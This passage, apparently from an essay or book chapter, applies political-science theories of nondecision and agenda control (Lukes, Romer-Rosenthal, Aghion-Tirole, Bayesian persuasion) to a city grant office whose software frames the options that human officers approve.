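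Wolfinger added that the necessary data are hard or impossible to gather, and that even the available data don't support sensible conclusions about who has power. Suppose a theory predicts that poor residents would demand better housing if nobody held them back, but they don't. Either somebody held them back or the theory is wrong, and Wolfinger saw no way to tell which.

Bachrach and Baratz had partly anticipated this. In 1963 they conceded that a nondecision is invisible, but said that a researcher can observe the grievance and the bias that works against it. Their example came from Vidich and Bensman's study of Springdale, a small town where school administrators had complaints about how the town treated them. The administrators kept quiet because they knew that rural values prevailed, that the town settled its affairs by unanimous vote, and that few professionals held leading posts. Wolfinger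 used the same study to show that anticipated reactions also helped people who wanted change. A club in Springdale prodded the village board into action, and the board gave way when enough people backed a proposal because its members feared that a rival slate of candidates would run against them.

In their 1970 book Bachrach and Baratz went further and treated nondecisions as a kind of decision, which made them easier to look for. Geoffrey Debnam then renewed the attack. In *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited* (1975), they accused him of contradicting himself by holding both that researchers could observe nondecisions with the ordinary techniques for studying decisions and that nondecisions were nonevents, which nobody can observe. Their reply is fair as a debating point, and it settles the matter for cases in which somebody did something, such as a clerk turning a caller away. It doesn't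 help much with Springdale, where the administrators kept quiet without anyone acting on their complaints.

Lukes gave a better answer. He argued that the critics had concluded that power was not exercised merely because its exercise was hard to show. Any claim that A exercised power over B includes a counterfactual about what B would have done if A had behaved differently. When A and B fight openly, this counterfactual is easy to support because B's wishes are known. Without an open fight, the researcher needs other grounds for saying what B would have done, and must also identify the mechanism by which A prevented it. Lukes didn't claim that this was easy, but he showed that Dahl's side also needed counterfactuals and had chosen cases in which open conflict supplied them.

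### Shaping what people want

Bachrach and Baratz still required a grievance before concluding that power had kept a matter from being decided. If an observer finds no conflict, open or hidden, they said, the observer must presume that people agree with the way things are. They thought perhaps only a philosopher could usefully analyze whether such agreement is genuine.

Lukes called Dahl's view of power one-dimensional and Bachrach and Baratz's two-dimensional, and he added a third dimension, in which one party shapes what another wants. He asked whether it isn't "the supreme exercise of power" to give other people the desires you want them to have, since they will then comply without a struggle. They might accept their situation because they can't imagine another, because they think it is natural, or because they believe God ordained it.

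A homeowner who wants a ramp and knows that the city won't pay for one has a grievance, which a researcher could find by asking. After years of forms that list only roofs, porches and wiring, another homeowner might have come to think of a ramp as a private matter. This homeowner has no grievance, so on Bachrach and Baratz's account there is nothing to study, but Lukes would want to know where the belief came from. The same applies to an officer who has learned from the job that a safe home means a sound roof. Charles Perrow describes workers who defend conclusions that follow from premises their managers supplied, which is close to what Lukes had in mind.

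Lukes needed the idea of "real interests" to say that power has harmed somebody who doesn't complain. Real interests are what people would want if they could choose with some independence from whoever has power over them. Polsby had already objected to this kind of reasoning because it lets analysts accuse anyone who disagrees with them of "false consciousness". Lukes replied that people have to identify their real interests themselves, by choosing under better conditions, and that researchers can look for evidence of what they would choose. This test is reasonable in principle, but those conditions often don't exist anywhere.

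In the second edition, Lukes admitted that he had been wrong to say that A exercises power over B when A affects B contrary to B's interests. He now accepted that power is a capacity, which people may have without using, and that it can serve the interests of those subject to it. He also accepted that people have many interests, which can conflict, as they may have in Gary. Bachrach and Baratz had moved closer to Lukes's view in 1975. They suspected that their own idea of interests was too narrow to deal with a community in which nobody dissents, and they named Lukes and Crenson as possible guides.

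### Cases, options and premises that go missing

In *Agenda Democracy*, Carpenter (2022) connects this debate to Simon, recounting that postwar scholars concluded that much of political power rests in the premises of decisions, including information, attention and agendas. In a pipeline, a framer can use those premises in three ways to keep a matter from being decided: by stopping the case, by leaving out the option or by closing off the premise itself.

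Software or staff can remove cases before they reach a reviewer. Suppose that the city in fact received 11,200 forms, but the software closed 1,200 of them as incomplete before scoring, and the city counted only the other 10,000 as applications. An auditor who checks every signature would find all 3,000 signed files in order but would see none of the 1,200 closed forms. The city can still truthfully say that an officer approved every refusal, because a closure isn't a refusal. But no officer looked at the forms of about 30 percent of the 4,050 households that got nothing. The city paid 71.5 percent of the households it counted as applicants, but only about 64 percent of all those that submitted forms.

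The dismissals in Medicare's WISeR trial work somewhat like this. There are good reasons for them, such as sparing clinicians from reviewing medical necessity when the problem is a typing error. Whether they are harmless depends on what else is dismissed in the same way.

Some omissions favor the person concerned. One public-sector use of AI listed in *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023) is sorting immigration applications into low, medium and high risk of fraud, to inform how much human oversight each one gets. If a fraudulent application lands in the low-risk group, the applicant won't complain, and the people who might object to the approval probably don't know about it.

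An officer can't choose an option that the screen doesn't offer. If the only choices are a full grant and a refusal, an officer who would fund the roof but not the porch has to pick one of them, and the record will not show the decision the officer wanted to make. Schattschneider called the definition of the alternatives "the supreme instrument of power", and formal models of agenda control can quantify that power. A missing option affects even a reviewer who has plenty of time and defers to nobody, so better training for officers would not fix the problem.

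Premises are the hardest to challenge because a reviewer usually has no right to reopen them. An officer can override the recommendation in one case but has no way to record that the definition of a repair is wrong. An appeal may not help either if the appeal body considers only whether the officer applied the definition correctly. Every case can then be heard fairly without anyone reviewing the definition itself.

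A city can create a way for people to get excluded questions onto the agenda. Carpenter describes how antislavery campaigners in Britain and the United States petitioned their legislatures to take up a question that people in much of the earlier debate had assumed legislatures could not or should not address. *Nondecision Making*, an encyclopedia entry, likewise recommends bringing more people into a decision and giving them more knowledge. For the grant office, this could be a rule that puts a definition on the council's agenda once it receives a certain number of complaints.

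A closed premise is a nondecision only if something kept the question from ever coming up. If the council debated ramps in public and voted not to fund them, that was a decision, and the voters know whom to hold responsible. The council could also reasonably stop each officer from reopening the question, for the reason Simon gave about the fire chief who prefers parks.

### What logs and samples can recover

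Polsby's infinity of alternatives is much less of a problem in a pipeline than in a city. Each of the 1,200 closures is an event, and if the city keeps proper logs, they record the time, the rule that applied and the name of a person who wanted money for a house. These people pursued a goal and didn't reach it, which meets even Polsby's standard for what a researcher may count. The observability objection therefore mostly fails for cases that drop out along the way, provided that someone keeps the logs and someone else reads them.

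The city can use a random sample to estimate how many of the closed forms would have led to grants if the software had let them through, which it can't learn from a log. Suppose it draws 200 of the 1,200 closed forms at random, contacts the applicants for the missing details, and sends the completed forms through scoring and, where necessary, to an officer. If 60 of the 200 end in a grant, the best estimate is that 30 percent of all the closed forms would have done so, or 360 households. The 95 percent margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way, so the true number is probably between about 280 and 440. Even the lower figure is nearly twice the 150 households that officers help through overrides in a year.

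The other 140 sampled applicants would have got nothing anyway. Their forms were incomplete and their cases were weak, and either problem alone would have stopped a grant. Lukes says that when two causes are each sufficient, both exercise power in an "operative" sense but neither is "effective", because removing one wouldn't change the result. A city that wants to know whom its closing rule hurt should therefore count only the 60.

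A sample that turns up no errors still limits how common they are likely to be, though it doesn't rule them out. If none of the 200 forms had led to a grant, the city could be about 95 percent confident that the true share was below 1.5 percent, or roughly 18 households. The same approach works for the 7,000 automatic payments, where it would find people the city should not have paid. It would also work for low-risk immigration applications, or for records that a tool like the Home Office's ranks too low for any caseworker to reach.

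Measuring the effect of a missing option takes an experiment, because past decisions don't show how often officers would have chosen it. The city could add a "partial grant" button to 300 of the 3,000 cases, chosen at random. If officers used it in 60 of them, the city would know that the two-button screen was keeping officers from their preferred decision in about a fifth of cases. It could then compare the 300 cases with the rest to find out whether partial grants mostly replaced refusals or full grants. CMS introduced partial approvals in WISeR for everyone at once, so a researcher there could compare decisions before and after, but would have trouble separating the effect of the new option from that of anything else that changed at the same time.

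Sampling can miss faults in a pipeline's premises because the people who check the sample usually work from the same premises. An officer who reopens a closed form asking for a ramp will find that a ramp isn't a repair and that the household would have got nothing. A thousand such checks would all confirm that the pipeline works. To test the definition of a repair, somebody would have to review the sample under a different definition.

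People who never sent in a form are harder to find. Some started the form and gave up, and the log may not include them unless a designer arranged to save unfinished forms. Some phoned and were told they needn't bother. Others never heard of the program. No sample of submitted forms will include any of these people, so the city would have to look for grievances, as Bachrach and Baratz recommended, for example with a household survey. Wolfinger noted, however, that Bachrach and Baratz had themselves surveyed Baltimore residents and made almost no use of the results.

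A survey would find the homeowner who wants a ramp and has given up, but it would probably miss the one who thinks of a ramp as a private matter. Crenson's method of comparing cities may be the best available way to detect the second case. If a neighboring city with similar houses and residents lists ramps on its form and gets 400 requests a year, the lack of requests in the first city starts to look like a result of its form. This comparison would have the same weaknesses as Crenson's comparison of Gary and East Chicago, but it would still be much easier than arguing about residents' real interests.

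### Was it deliberate?

Bachrach and Baratz didn't think power had to be conscious. In 1962 they suggested that an elite might dominate a city without knowing it, because nobody had ever seriously challenged its position. Theorists still disagree about whether this counts as power when no one intends it, and *nobody to shoot* (2012), a dialogue between Lukes and another theorist, discusses the related question of who is responsible.

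Intent makes no financial difference to the 360 households, but it matters to anyone who wants to fix the problem. An oversight can be fixed with a better form, while fixing a deliberate nondecision takes somebody with authority over the person who made it. Bachrach and Baratz answered the objection that identifying intent requires mind-reading by pointing out that courts routinely infer it from behavior. Intent is easier to infer in pipelines than in city politics, since changes to software often come with a date, an author and a stated reason.

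Suppose that in March a programmer makes "age of roof" a required field because the model needs it, without considering that people who inherited their house may not know the answer. Closures rise, and until September this is an oversight. Then a manager learns from the sample that the city is closing the forms of about 360 households that would otherwise have got a grant. If the manager keeps the rule because this year's budget is already spent, it becomes a deliberate way of keeping those households from an officer. If the manager also cancels next year's sample, the council may never find out that there was anything to decide.

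## What can be gained by choosing the options another person must approve?

Even if every form reaches an officer who knows all the facts, the framer still writes the proposal. Economists and political scientists have worked out how much the framer gains from this, mostly by treating an agenda as a menu of final choices. Carpenter wants a broader meaning that includes issues left off the menu, but the narrow one is easier to calculate with.

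### A sum to accept or reject

Suppose that for large repairs, the city's pipeline proposes a payment and the officer can only accept or reject it. For one leaking roof, the officer thinks the right payment is $4,000 and considers overpaying as bad as underpaying by the same amount. If the officer rejects the proposal, the household gets nothing. What happens after a rejection is called the reversion outcome.

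Let R be the officer's ideal sum, r the sum the city pays after a rejection and p the proposal. The officer accepts when p is at least as close to the ideal as r is:

|p − R| ≤ |r − R|

The officer's ideal payment is $4,000, and the officer accepts any sum up to $8,000 because none is further from that ideal than paying nothing. A framer who wants to pay $10,000 can therefore get $8,000 approved, though a cautious one would propose a dollar less, since the officer is indifferent between $8,000 and nothing. A framer who wants to pay only $1,000 can get that approved too, since the officer prefers it to paying nothing.

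The officer makes no mistake and defers to nobody, yet the payment for the same roof differs by $7,000 depending on who wrote the proposal. An auditor would find no overrides in either case, as the rule of anticipated reactions predicts.

In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) built this model for local referendums in the United States, in which an agency proposes a budget and residents vote yes or no. They assumed that the agency wants to spend as much as it can. When only one body can make proposals, they showed, the budget need not be the one the median voter wants, because that voter can't hold out for a better offer. The usual theory at the time held that competition between two candidates would produce the median voter's preferred budget.

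### What happens after a rejection

If the city pays $3,000 after a rejection, the officer accepts only sums between $3,000 and $5,000. A framer can move the payment as far from the officer's ideal as the reversion outcome (here $3,000) is, but no further.

| City pays after a rejection | Officer accepts | Framer who wants $10,000 gets | Framer who wants $1,000 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 to $8,000 | $8,000 | $1,000 |
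| $2,000 | $2,000 to $6,000 | $6,000 | $2,000 |
| $3,000 | $3,000 to $5,000 | $5,000 | $3,000 |
| $4,000 | $4,000 only | $4,000 | $4,000 |

Romer and Rosenthal illustrate this with a highway department that must demolish an old bridge to build a new one. The worse the old bridge is, the more money voters will approve for its replacement. Yet in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, if a new bridge is worth building, its best size doesn't depend on the state of the old one.

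Something similar can happen to a conscientious officer. Suppose a ceiling is about to collapse, and the officer considers each dollar of underpayment twice as bad as a dollar of overpayment. Paying nothing, which is $4,000 too little, is then as bad as paying $8,000 too much. The officer therefore accepts anything up to $12,000, and the framer who wants $10,000 gets all of it. A framer who wants to spend has the most power over the officer when refusing would do the most harm.

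Romer and Rosenthal found that most voters may be better off if the agency can raise some taxes without asking them than if it needs their approval for every dollar, a result they admit looks perverse. In the grant office, the city could pay $3,000 automatically and require the officer's signature only for a different sum. The officer would have less formal authority, but the framer who wants $10,000 would get $5,000 instead of $8,000. For the same reason, they doubted a proposal then before Congress to review federal programs from a base of zero every five years, which they thought could strengthen agencies whose programs lawmakers would never abolish.

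The 1978 paper also proposed a test but didn't report results. In Oregon, school districts needed voters' approval to spend more than a legal base, which grew by 6 percent a year from 1916 amounts. The base varied widely and was zero in many districts. If the model is right, districts with a low base should have spent more, other things equal, whereas under the competitive theory the base should have made no difference.

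In these referendums, the agency writes the proposal but can't change the reversion outcome, which is set by law. In a pipeline, the person who frames the options may control both. For example, a manager who writes the proposals and sends rejected cases to the back of a six-month queue makes rejection worse, so officers sign proposals they would otherwise turn down.

### When the framer has to guess

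The model makes the strong assumption that the framer knows exactly what the officer will accept. Rosenthal acknowledged in *The Setter Model* (2012) that it puts "enormous, restrictive structure on the political process." An earlier follow-up, Romer and Rosenthal's *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (1979), dealt with agencies that don't know who will turn out to vote.

Suppose that half the officers consider $4,000 the ideal payment, the other half consider $3,000 ideal, and software assigns cases at random. If rejection pays nothing, a proposal of $8,000 passes half the time and pays $4,000 on average. A proposal of $6,000 always passes, so a framer who wants a high average payment would choose $6,000 over $8,000. A framer who could choose the officer would send every case to someone who accepts $8,000, so random assignment costs the framer $2,000 a case.

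If 80 percent of officers had the higher ideal, proposing $8,000 would pay $6,400 on average. The framer would take that gamble, and the override rate would rise from zero to 20 percent because there would be more lenient officers to exploit.

### Letting the officer change the sum

If the officer may write in any amount, the payment is $4,000 regardless of who makes the proposal or what happens after a rejection. In this model, a full right to amend therefore removes all of the framer's power.

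A limited right to amend can have no effect on the outcome. Suppose the officer may cut a proposal by up to 10 percent. The framer who wants $10,000 proposes about $8,890, the officer cuts it to $8,000, and the household receives the same amount as it would have without the right to amend. The city's records would now show an officer correcting every proposal. Partial approval in Medicare's WISeR trial is also a limited right, since the clinician can't suggest a different treatment.

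The city may also have good reasons to refuse officers a full right to amend proposals. If the council wants to pay $1,000 a roof to help four times as many households, an officer who changes every proposal to $4,000 defeats a policy that voters can hold the council responsible for. The council could instead let officers amend freely within a range it sets. This would limit the power of the manager who writes the proposals without giving officers control of the policy.

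### Why the order of votes matters to a committee

A framer can do much more with a group that votes. Suppose that a committee of three decides which repairs next year's program will favor. It currently favors plumbing. The clerk who schedules the votes would like wiring best, then roofs, then porches, and plumbing least. The members rank the options as follows:

| Member | First | Second | Third | Last |
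|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Plumbing | Wiring | Roofs | Porches |
| Ben | Roofs | Porches | Plumbing | Wiring |
| Cara | Porches | Plumbing | Wiring | Roofs |

The clerk first puts porches against plumbing, and porches win with votes from Ben and Cara. Roofs then beat porches with votes from Ana and Ben, and wiring beats roofs with votes from Ana and Cara. The committee ends up with wiring, although all three members would rather have kept plumbing.

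These rankings come from an example in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023). Richard McKelvey proved the general result in 1976. When people vote by majority on policies that differ in several ways at once, usually no policy beats all the others. Someone who controls the order of votes can then lead the group from any policy to any other, as long as the voters consider only the vote in front of them.

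In the 1970s, Michael Levine belonged to a flying club that had to choose a fleet of aircraft. He and Charles Plott designed a series of votes that led the club to the fleet the two men wanted. They couldn't observe what the club would have chosen under another agenda, so they also ran laboratory experiments, in which groups with the same mix of preferences made different choices under different agendas.

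Voters who think ahead can protect themselves if the clerk must publish the whole schedule before voting starts. In the committee example, the clerk can then get roofs but not wiring. But Ali and colleagues prove that this protection can disappear if the clerk may choose each proposal after seeing the last vote. With three rounds of voting, the members know that if they reject porches in the first round, the clerk still has enough time to get roofs. Their first vote is therefore in effect a choice between wiring and roofs, and both Ana and Cara prefer wiring. The clerk's advantage depends on a deadline, because an agenda-setter has much less power when members can reopen the matter forever.

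None of this works on a single officer whose preferences are consistent, meaning that someone who prefers wiring to roofs and roofs to porches also prefers wiring to porches. Such an officer accepts only changes that are improvements, and so prefers the last option to the first. The framer could have proposed the last option at the start, and so gains nothing from the order. An officer who judges by cost in the morning and by need in the afternoon is not consistent, and could cycle through the options as the committee did.

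Adding a second officer doesn't create this problem if both must sign, because each can veto a change for the worse. A second officer can even limit the framer. If one officer accepts up to $8,000 and the other up to $6,000, the framer can get at most $6,000.

### A limit on rejections

Some offices discourage officers from departing from recommendations too often. Suppose the pipeline makes 100 large-repair proposals a year, rejection pays nothing, and a rule allows the officer to reject at most five. A framer who wants $10,000 can then propose $10,000 every time. The officer rejects five proposals and must sign the other 95, including payments the officer considers worse than paying nothing. The framer gains whenever the limit is below 20 rejections, because at 20 the city would pay $800,000, the same as if the framer had proposed $8,000 in all 100 cases.

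Paperwork has a similar but milder effect. If writing a justification for a rejection bothers the officer as much as a $500 error in the payment, the officer will accept up to $8,500.

Tschiatschek and colleagues consider such limits from the policymaker's side. A cautious policymaker could choose the algorithm A that gives the best result when officers do the most damage the limit allows:

A* = arg max over A of [ min over π in Π(A) of F(π) ]

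Here F measures how well the results meet the policymaker's aims, and Π(A) is the set of all ways officers could decide cases under that algorithm.

One paper's simulation used 506 housing records and a model that gave certain weights to accuracy and to two measures of fairness. Many quite different weights would have led to the same decisions in all but 1 percent of cases, or about five records. The paper presents this as evidence that reviewers with very little discretion can blur a policymaker's values. But it also suggests that the policymaker's choice of weights made little difference on these data, whatever reviewers did. More worryingly for anyone who trusts careful reviewers, the fairness measures got worse when simulated reviewers corrected recommendations to match the recorded outcomes, because the records themselves contained bias.

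### Announcing in advance what will be approved

The officer in the take-it-or-leave-it model is weak partly because the framer moves first. Suppose the officer instead announces, before seeing any proposal, that they will approve only sums between $3,500 and $4,500. If the framer who wants $10,000 believes this, they will propose $4,500.

The framer has reason to doubt the officer's announcement, because the officer would still rather sign a $6,000 proposal than leave the household with nothing. The announcement works only if something forces the officer to keep to it, such as a published rule that makes a signature on $6,000 invalid. Such a rule gives the officer more control over the result by taking away the freedom to decide when signing.

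Economists call this the delegated choice problem. Hajiaghayi and Shin (2025), in *Algorithmic Delegated Choice*, trace it to Bengt Holmström's work in 1978. In his model, one person lets a better-informed person choose, but only from a permitted set. Holmström found conditions under which the best permitted set is a single range, and showed that the range should widen as the two people's aims become more similar.

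Later models let the approver choose among separate plans. Suppose a framer sees several repair plans for a house and proposes one, while the approver sees only the proposed plan but can tell what it is worth. Jon Kleinberg and Robert Kleinberg showed in 2018 that if the approver sets a suitable minimum value and rejects any plan worth less, the approver is guaranteed at least half of what they would get by seeing every plan and picking the best. To see why, let M be the average value of the best plan and set the minimum at t = M/2. Let q be the chance that at least one plan is worth t or more.

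Whenever a plan clears it, the approver gets at least t, which adds qt to the average. The approver also gets whatever the proposed plan is worth above t. If the plans' values are independent, then for any given plan there is a chance of at least 1 − q that no other plan clears the bar, and the framer then has nothing else to propose. Added up over all the plans, the average amount above the bar is at least M − t, so the approver gets at least

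qt + (1 − q)(M − t) = M/2

If the best plan is worth $10,000 on average, a bar of $5,000 guarantees the city an average of at least $5,000, however selfishly the framer picks. When all the plans' values come from the same distribution, the guarantee rises to about 63 percent of the best plan's average value, or $6,300.

The guarantee depends on the approver knowing what a proposed plan is worth, and an officer with four minutes may not be able to tell. Hajiaghayi and Shin report that no rule can promise any fixed share of the ideal result if the approver can only permit or ban plans in advance, without seeing their actual value. What each party knows therefore matters as much as which one writes the proposal.

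To set the bar correctly, the approver also needs to know roughly how good plans tend to be. In *Delegation without Priors*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) ask what an approver should do without that knowledge when the framer always wants a somewhat higher sum. Their best rule offers a default sum, bans everything just above it, and permits a higher range whose limits are partly random. The gap stops a framer from raising every payment a little, because any increase from the default must be large.

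Suppose the right payment lies between $0 and $10,000 and the framer always wants $5,000 more than the approver. By He and colleagues' formula, the default is about $4,080 and the next permitted sum is at least $5,920. This rule cuts the worst-case average squared error by about a third compared with the best non-random rule. Most of the structure would suit a grant office, which could offer a standard grant and a separate track for large ones. The random limits would be harder to explain to a homeowner who had missed a larger grant because of a random draw.

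### When fewer options improve decisions

So far, the framer and the officer have wanted different things. Manuel Gomez Rodriguez and colleagues have run experiments in which the people who set the options and the people who choose among them both want the right answer.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, asked 2,751 people to identify the objects in 1,200 distorted photographs, and collected 194,407 answers. There were 16 possible labels, such as truck, bear and clock. Software scored each label and showed people only the likelier ones. The researchers used 120 photographs with known answers to control how often the correct label was missing from this short list. In the strict version, people had to choose from the list, while in the lenient version they could also click "Other" and pick any label.

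On their own, people were right 76 percent of the time and the software 84.8 percent. At every competitive setting of the software, people gave more correct answers with the strict list than with the lenient one, which had an "Other" button for answers outside the list. De Toni, Okati and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets*, explain that people using the lenient version found the correct answer outside the list less often than they gave a wrong answer when the correct one was on it. This comparison somewhat overstates the harm done by the "Other" button, because some people would have picked a wrong label from the strict list too.

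The "Other" button gives an officer a kind of right to amend. It protects the officer from a framer with different aims, but it can lead to more mistakes when the officer and framer share the same aim and the software is more accurate than the officer. A city can't tell from the screen which situation it is in.

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on a series of linked choices. In the experiment, 1,600 people played 16,000 rounds of a game in which a wildfire spreads across a grid of 100 tiles. At each step, the player put out the fire on one burning tile. An AI agent rated the burning tiles, and players could choose only among those rated close to the best. The researchers varied how close a rating had to be, from leaving almost no choice to leaving every burning tile available.

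At the best setting, players did 29.65 percent better than players with a free choice, on a measure based on how many tiles caught fire. They also did 2.31 percent better than the AI agent playing alone. Most of the improvement over unaided players therefore came from following the agent closely, and human judgment added a little. The researchers tested dozens of settings and reported the best, which may overstate the small margin over the agent. They also note that they studied only one toy game.

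A list of options that improves average accuracy can still cause errors in particular cases. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, count harm whenever someone would have been right alone but goes wrong with the system. For example, a person may recognize a truck when "truck" isn't on the list. If shortening a list never makes someone miss a correct answer that is still on it, these are the only cases of harm, and researchers can estimate how common they are before anyone uses the system. That assumption is plausible but impossible to verify, so Straitouri and colleagues also give upper and lower limits on how common harm is, using a weaker assumption that an experiment can check. In data from two studies with human participants, they found a trade-off between accuracy and harm.

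A trial of the "partial grant" button in the grant office would show how many decisions the two-button screen rules out, but not how many of those decisions were correct. Everyone in the photograph experiment would agree on whether a photograph shows a truck, but the officer who thinks a roof deserves $4,000 and the framer who wants $1,000 disagree about the right answer.

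## When does the person who signs have real authority?

The officer who thought a roof deserved $4,000 could at least reject a proposal for $10,000, because that officer knew what the roof needed. With only four minutes per case, many officers won't know what a case needs. They can have every formal right, including a full right to amend, and still have little effect on the outcome.

Aghion and Tirole (1997) model this problem in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. They split Simon's idea of authority as a right to choose what others do into formal authority (the recognized right to decide) and real authority (effective control over decisions). Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a company's board but limited control over it. Top executives may dominate the board, and they in turn often rubber-stamp projects that the company's divisions propose.

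### Who knows the facts

Suppose the pipeline proposes one of several repair plans for each house, and the officer may accept it or choose another. Some plans, such as removing a sound roof, are harmful enough that picking blindly is worse than doing nothing. The officer has probability E of learning what every plan is worth, and the proposer, meaning the analysts and their software, has probability e.

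An informed officer chooses the plan they like best. An uninformed officer accepts the proposal, because on average it beats doing nothing. If neither side knows the facts, no plan goes ahead. With E = 0.1 and e = 0.9, cases divide like this:

- The officer's choice stands in E = 10 percent of cases.
- The proposer's choice stands in (1 − E)e = 81 percent.
- Neither is informed in (1 − E)(1 − e) = 9 percent.

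The officer has formal authority over every case but real authority over only a tenth of them.

An override rate would make even that tenth look smaller. In one version of the model, only two plans are worth considering, the officer's favorite and the proposer's, and these are the same plan with probability α. If α is two-thirds, an informed officer overrules an informed proposer in 0.1 × 0.9 × ⅓ = 3 percent of cases. In another 6 percent, the officer knows the facts and agrees with the proposal, so there is no override to count. (In the last 1 percent, the officer knows the facts and the proposer has nothing to propose.)

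Aghion and Tirole suggest other ways to find out who has real authority, such as checking whose interests the decisions serve or whom people in the organization try to win over. If roofing contractors who want more work take the analysts to lunch and ignore the officers, the analysts may have the real authority. They also warn that any count of overruled proposals is distorted, because people adjust their proposals to the reactions they expect.

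An uninformed officer also has some power if the proposer can prove what a plan is worth, because the officer can refuse to sign until the proposer shows that the plan isn't harmful. The officer can then block harmful plans, but the proposer still chooses among the rest.

### How much checking is worth the effort

E depends on how much effort the officer puts into learning the facts. Suppose the officer's favorite plan is worth $9,000 to the officer, and the proposer's favorite, if different, is worth nothing to them. With α at two-thirds, the proposer's favorite is worth $6,000 to the officer on average. An officer who doesn't check gets that average only when the proposer knows the facts, so they can expect 0.9 × $6,000 = $5,400. Knowing the facts would raise this to $9,000, a gain of $3,600. In general, the gain is (1 − αe)B, where B is the value of the officer's favorite plan.

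The officer should keep checking until the cost of a little more E equals what it brings in. If g(E) is the cost of the effort and g′(E) is the rate at which that cost rises, the officer stops where

(1 − αe)B = g′(E)

Each percentage point of E is worth 1 percent of the gain, or $36 here. Suppose the next point costs the officer $3.60 of effort for every point already reached. At 10 percent, the next point costs $36, so the officer stops there. The table shows what happens if the pipeline improves and the cost of effort stays the same.

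| Proposer knows the facts | Both prefer the same plan | Gain from checking | Officer knows the facts | Proposer's choice stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | $6,000 | 16.7% | 41.7% |
| 90% | 67% | $3,600 | 10% | 81% |
| 90% | 90% | $1,710 | 4.8% | 85.7% |
| 99% | 90% | $981 | 2.7% | 96.3% |

As the pipeline improves and becomes better aligned, the officer has less reason to check. The officer doesn't lose by checking less. Before counting effort, the average case is worth $4,000 to the officer in the first row and about $8,050 in the last. If a city sees its officers checking less, the reason may be better software rather than laziness.

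The officer decides how much to check based on what they believe α is, and the danger is that someone else can change α. Suppose a manager quietly retrains the model to favor cheap plans, so that the proposer's favorite now matches the officer's only a third of the time. An officer who still believes in the last row of the table will still learn the facts in 2.7 percent of cases. Out of 3,000 cases a year, overrides would rise from about 8 to 54. Someone comparing the two years would almost certainly notice, but if the cases were split among ten officers, each would see only about five bad proposals and might attribute them to chance.

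### Busy officers, urgent cases and second signatures

Overload lowers E further. In the example with E at 10 percent, an officer who takes on twice as many cases with the same total attention will know the facts in only 5 percent of them. Aghion and Tirole find that the best organization in their model always overloads its supervisors somewhat, because subordinates work harder to find good projects when they expect the supervisor to be too busy to overrule them. A supervisor with time to spare couldn't get the same effect by promising not to examine the projects, because subordinates wouldn't believe the promise.

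This benefit depends on proposers putting in less effort when someone overrules them. The analysts who maintain the software might do so, but the software itself does not. So a city that overloads its officers gets most of the harm Aghion and Tirole describe and probably little of the benefit.

Urgency has a similar effect. If a leaking roof gets worse every day, each day of checking leaves the household worse off, and an officer who trusts the proposer enough will sign without checking. Aghion and Tirole suggest, without modeling it, that proposers could exploit this by submitting questionable plans late, though a late proposal might itself make the supervisor suspicious.

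Requiring two signatures may not help either. A second officer who knows the facts can limit a framer by vetoing more proposals, but if both officers have to find out the facts, each can rely on the other to do it. Suppose two officers share the stake equally, so that each cares half as much about getting a case right as a single officer would. By Aghion and Tirole's formula for several supervisors, each officer learns the facts in about 4.8 percent of cases, and at least one does in 9.3 percent, slightly less than one officer alone. If each cares as much as a single officer would, at least one learns the facts in 17.4 percent of cases. A second signature therefore helps much more if each officer has to answer fully for the decision.

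The proposer also has some control over how hard it is for the officer to check a proposal. Explaining which plans are serious candidates would make checking easier, but an informed officer may then overrule the proposer. Aghion and Tirole show that a proposer who knows the facts 90 percent of the time wants to help only if the officer's favorite plan gives the proposer, on average, more than 90 percent of the benefit that the proposer's own favorite would. When the two disagree more than that, the officer's right to overrule gives the proposer a reason to leave information out of the case file.

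### A flag that an alert officer follows

Suppose the officer reads everything on the screen without effort, reasons perfectly and knows exactly how the software works. A framer can still get far more refusals than the facts alone would produce. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, proved this with an example about a prosecutor and a judge, and their numbers also apply to the grant office.

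Officers receive 1,000 applications and can't tell which 300 are ineligible. They refuse an application when it is at least 50 percent likely to be ineligible. With no further information, each application has a 30 percent chance of being ineligible, so the officers pay all 1,000. If a fully accurate flag marks the ineligible applications, the officers refuse those 300.

A framer who wants as many refusals as possible would design a different flag. It marks all 300 ineligible applications and also 300 of the 700 eligible ones, or three-sevenths of them. The chance that a flagged application is ineligible is then

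0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.5

The officer refuses all 600 flagged applications and pays the other 400, which are certain to be eligible. The officer knows that only 30 percent of applications are ineligible and that someone built the flag to maximize refusals, and still refuses 60 percent. Ignoring the flag wouldn't make the officer any more accurate. (At exactly 50 percent the officer could go either way, so a cautious framer would flag 299 eligible applications.)

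The framer can get at most 600 applications refused, because the officer refuses a group only if at least half of it is ineligible, and only 300 applications are ineligible. If p is the share of applications that are ineligible and t is the certainty the officer requires, with t above p, the largest share the framer can get refused is p/t. An officer who required 75 percent certainty would refuse at most 400 applications, and one who required 90 percent would refuse at most 333. A higher standard of proof therefore limits the framer even if the officer never checks anything, but it also means paying more ineligible households when the evidence is uncertain.

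The flag helps the officer very little. Without it, the officer pays everyone and is right about the 700 eligible households. With it, the officer is right about the 300 ineligible households and the 400 unflagged eligible households, which is the same total. An auditor who checked only whether the flag catches ineligible applications would find that it catches them all.

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the framer settles the design in advance and can't change or hide the result in a particular case. They think this is reasonable for a school with a fixed grading policy or an agency with a fixed procedure for scoring hospitals. It also seems reasonable for software, which applies the same rule to every application until somebody edits it. If the framer can't commit in this way, 60 percent is still the most the framer could get.

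Another condition is that the officer sees only the flag. A pipeline might calculate a separate probability for each application but show "refuse" for all of them, which would be deliberate uncertainty absorption. If officers saw the probabilities, they could pay some of the eligible households that were flagged along with the ineligible ones.

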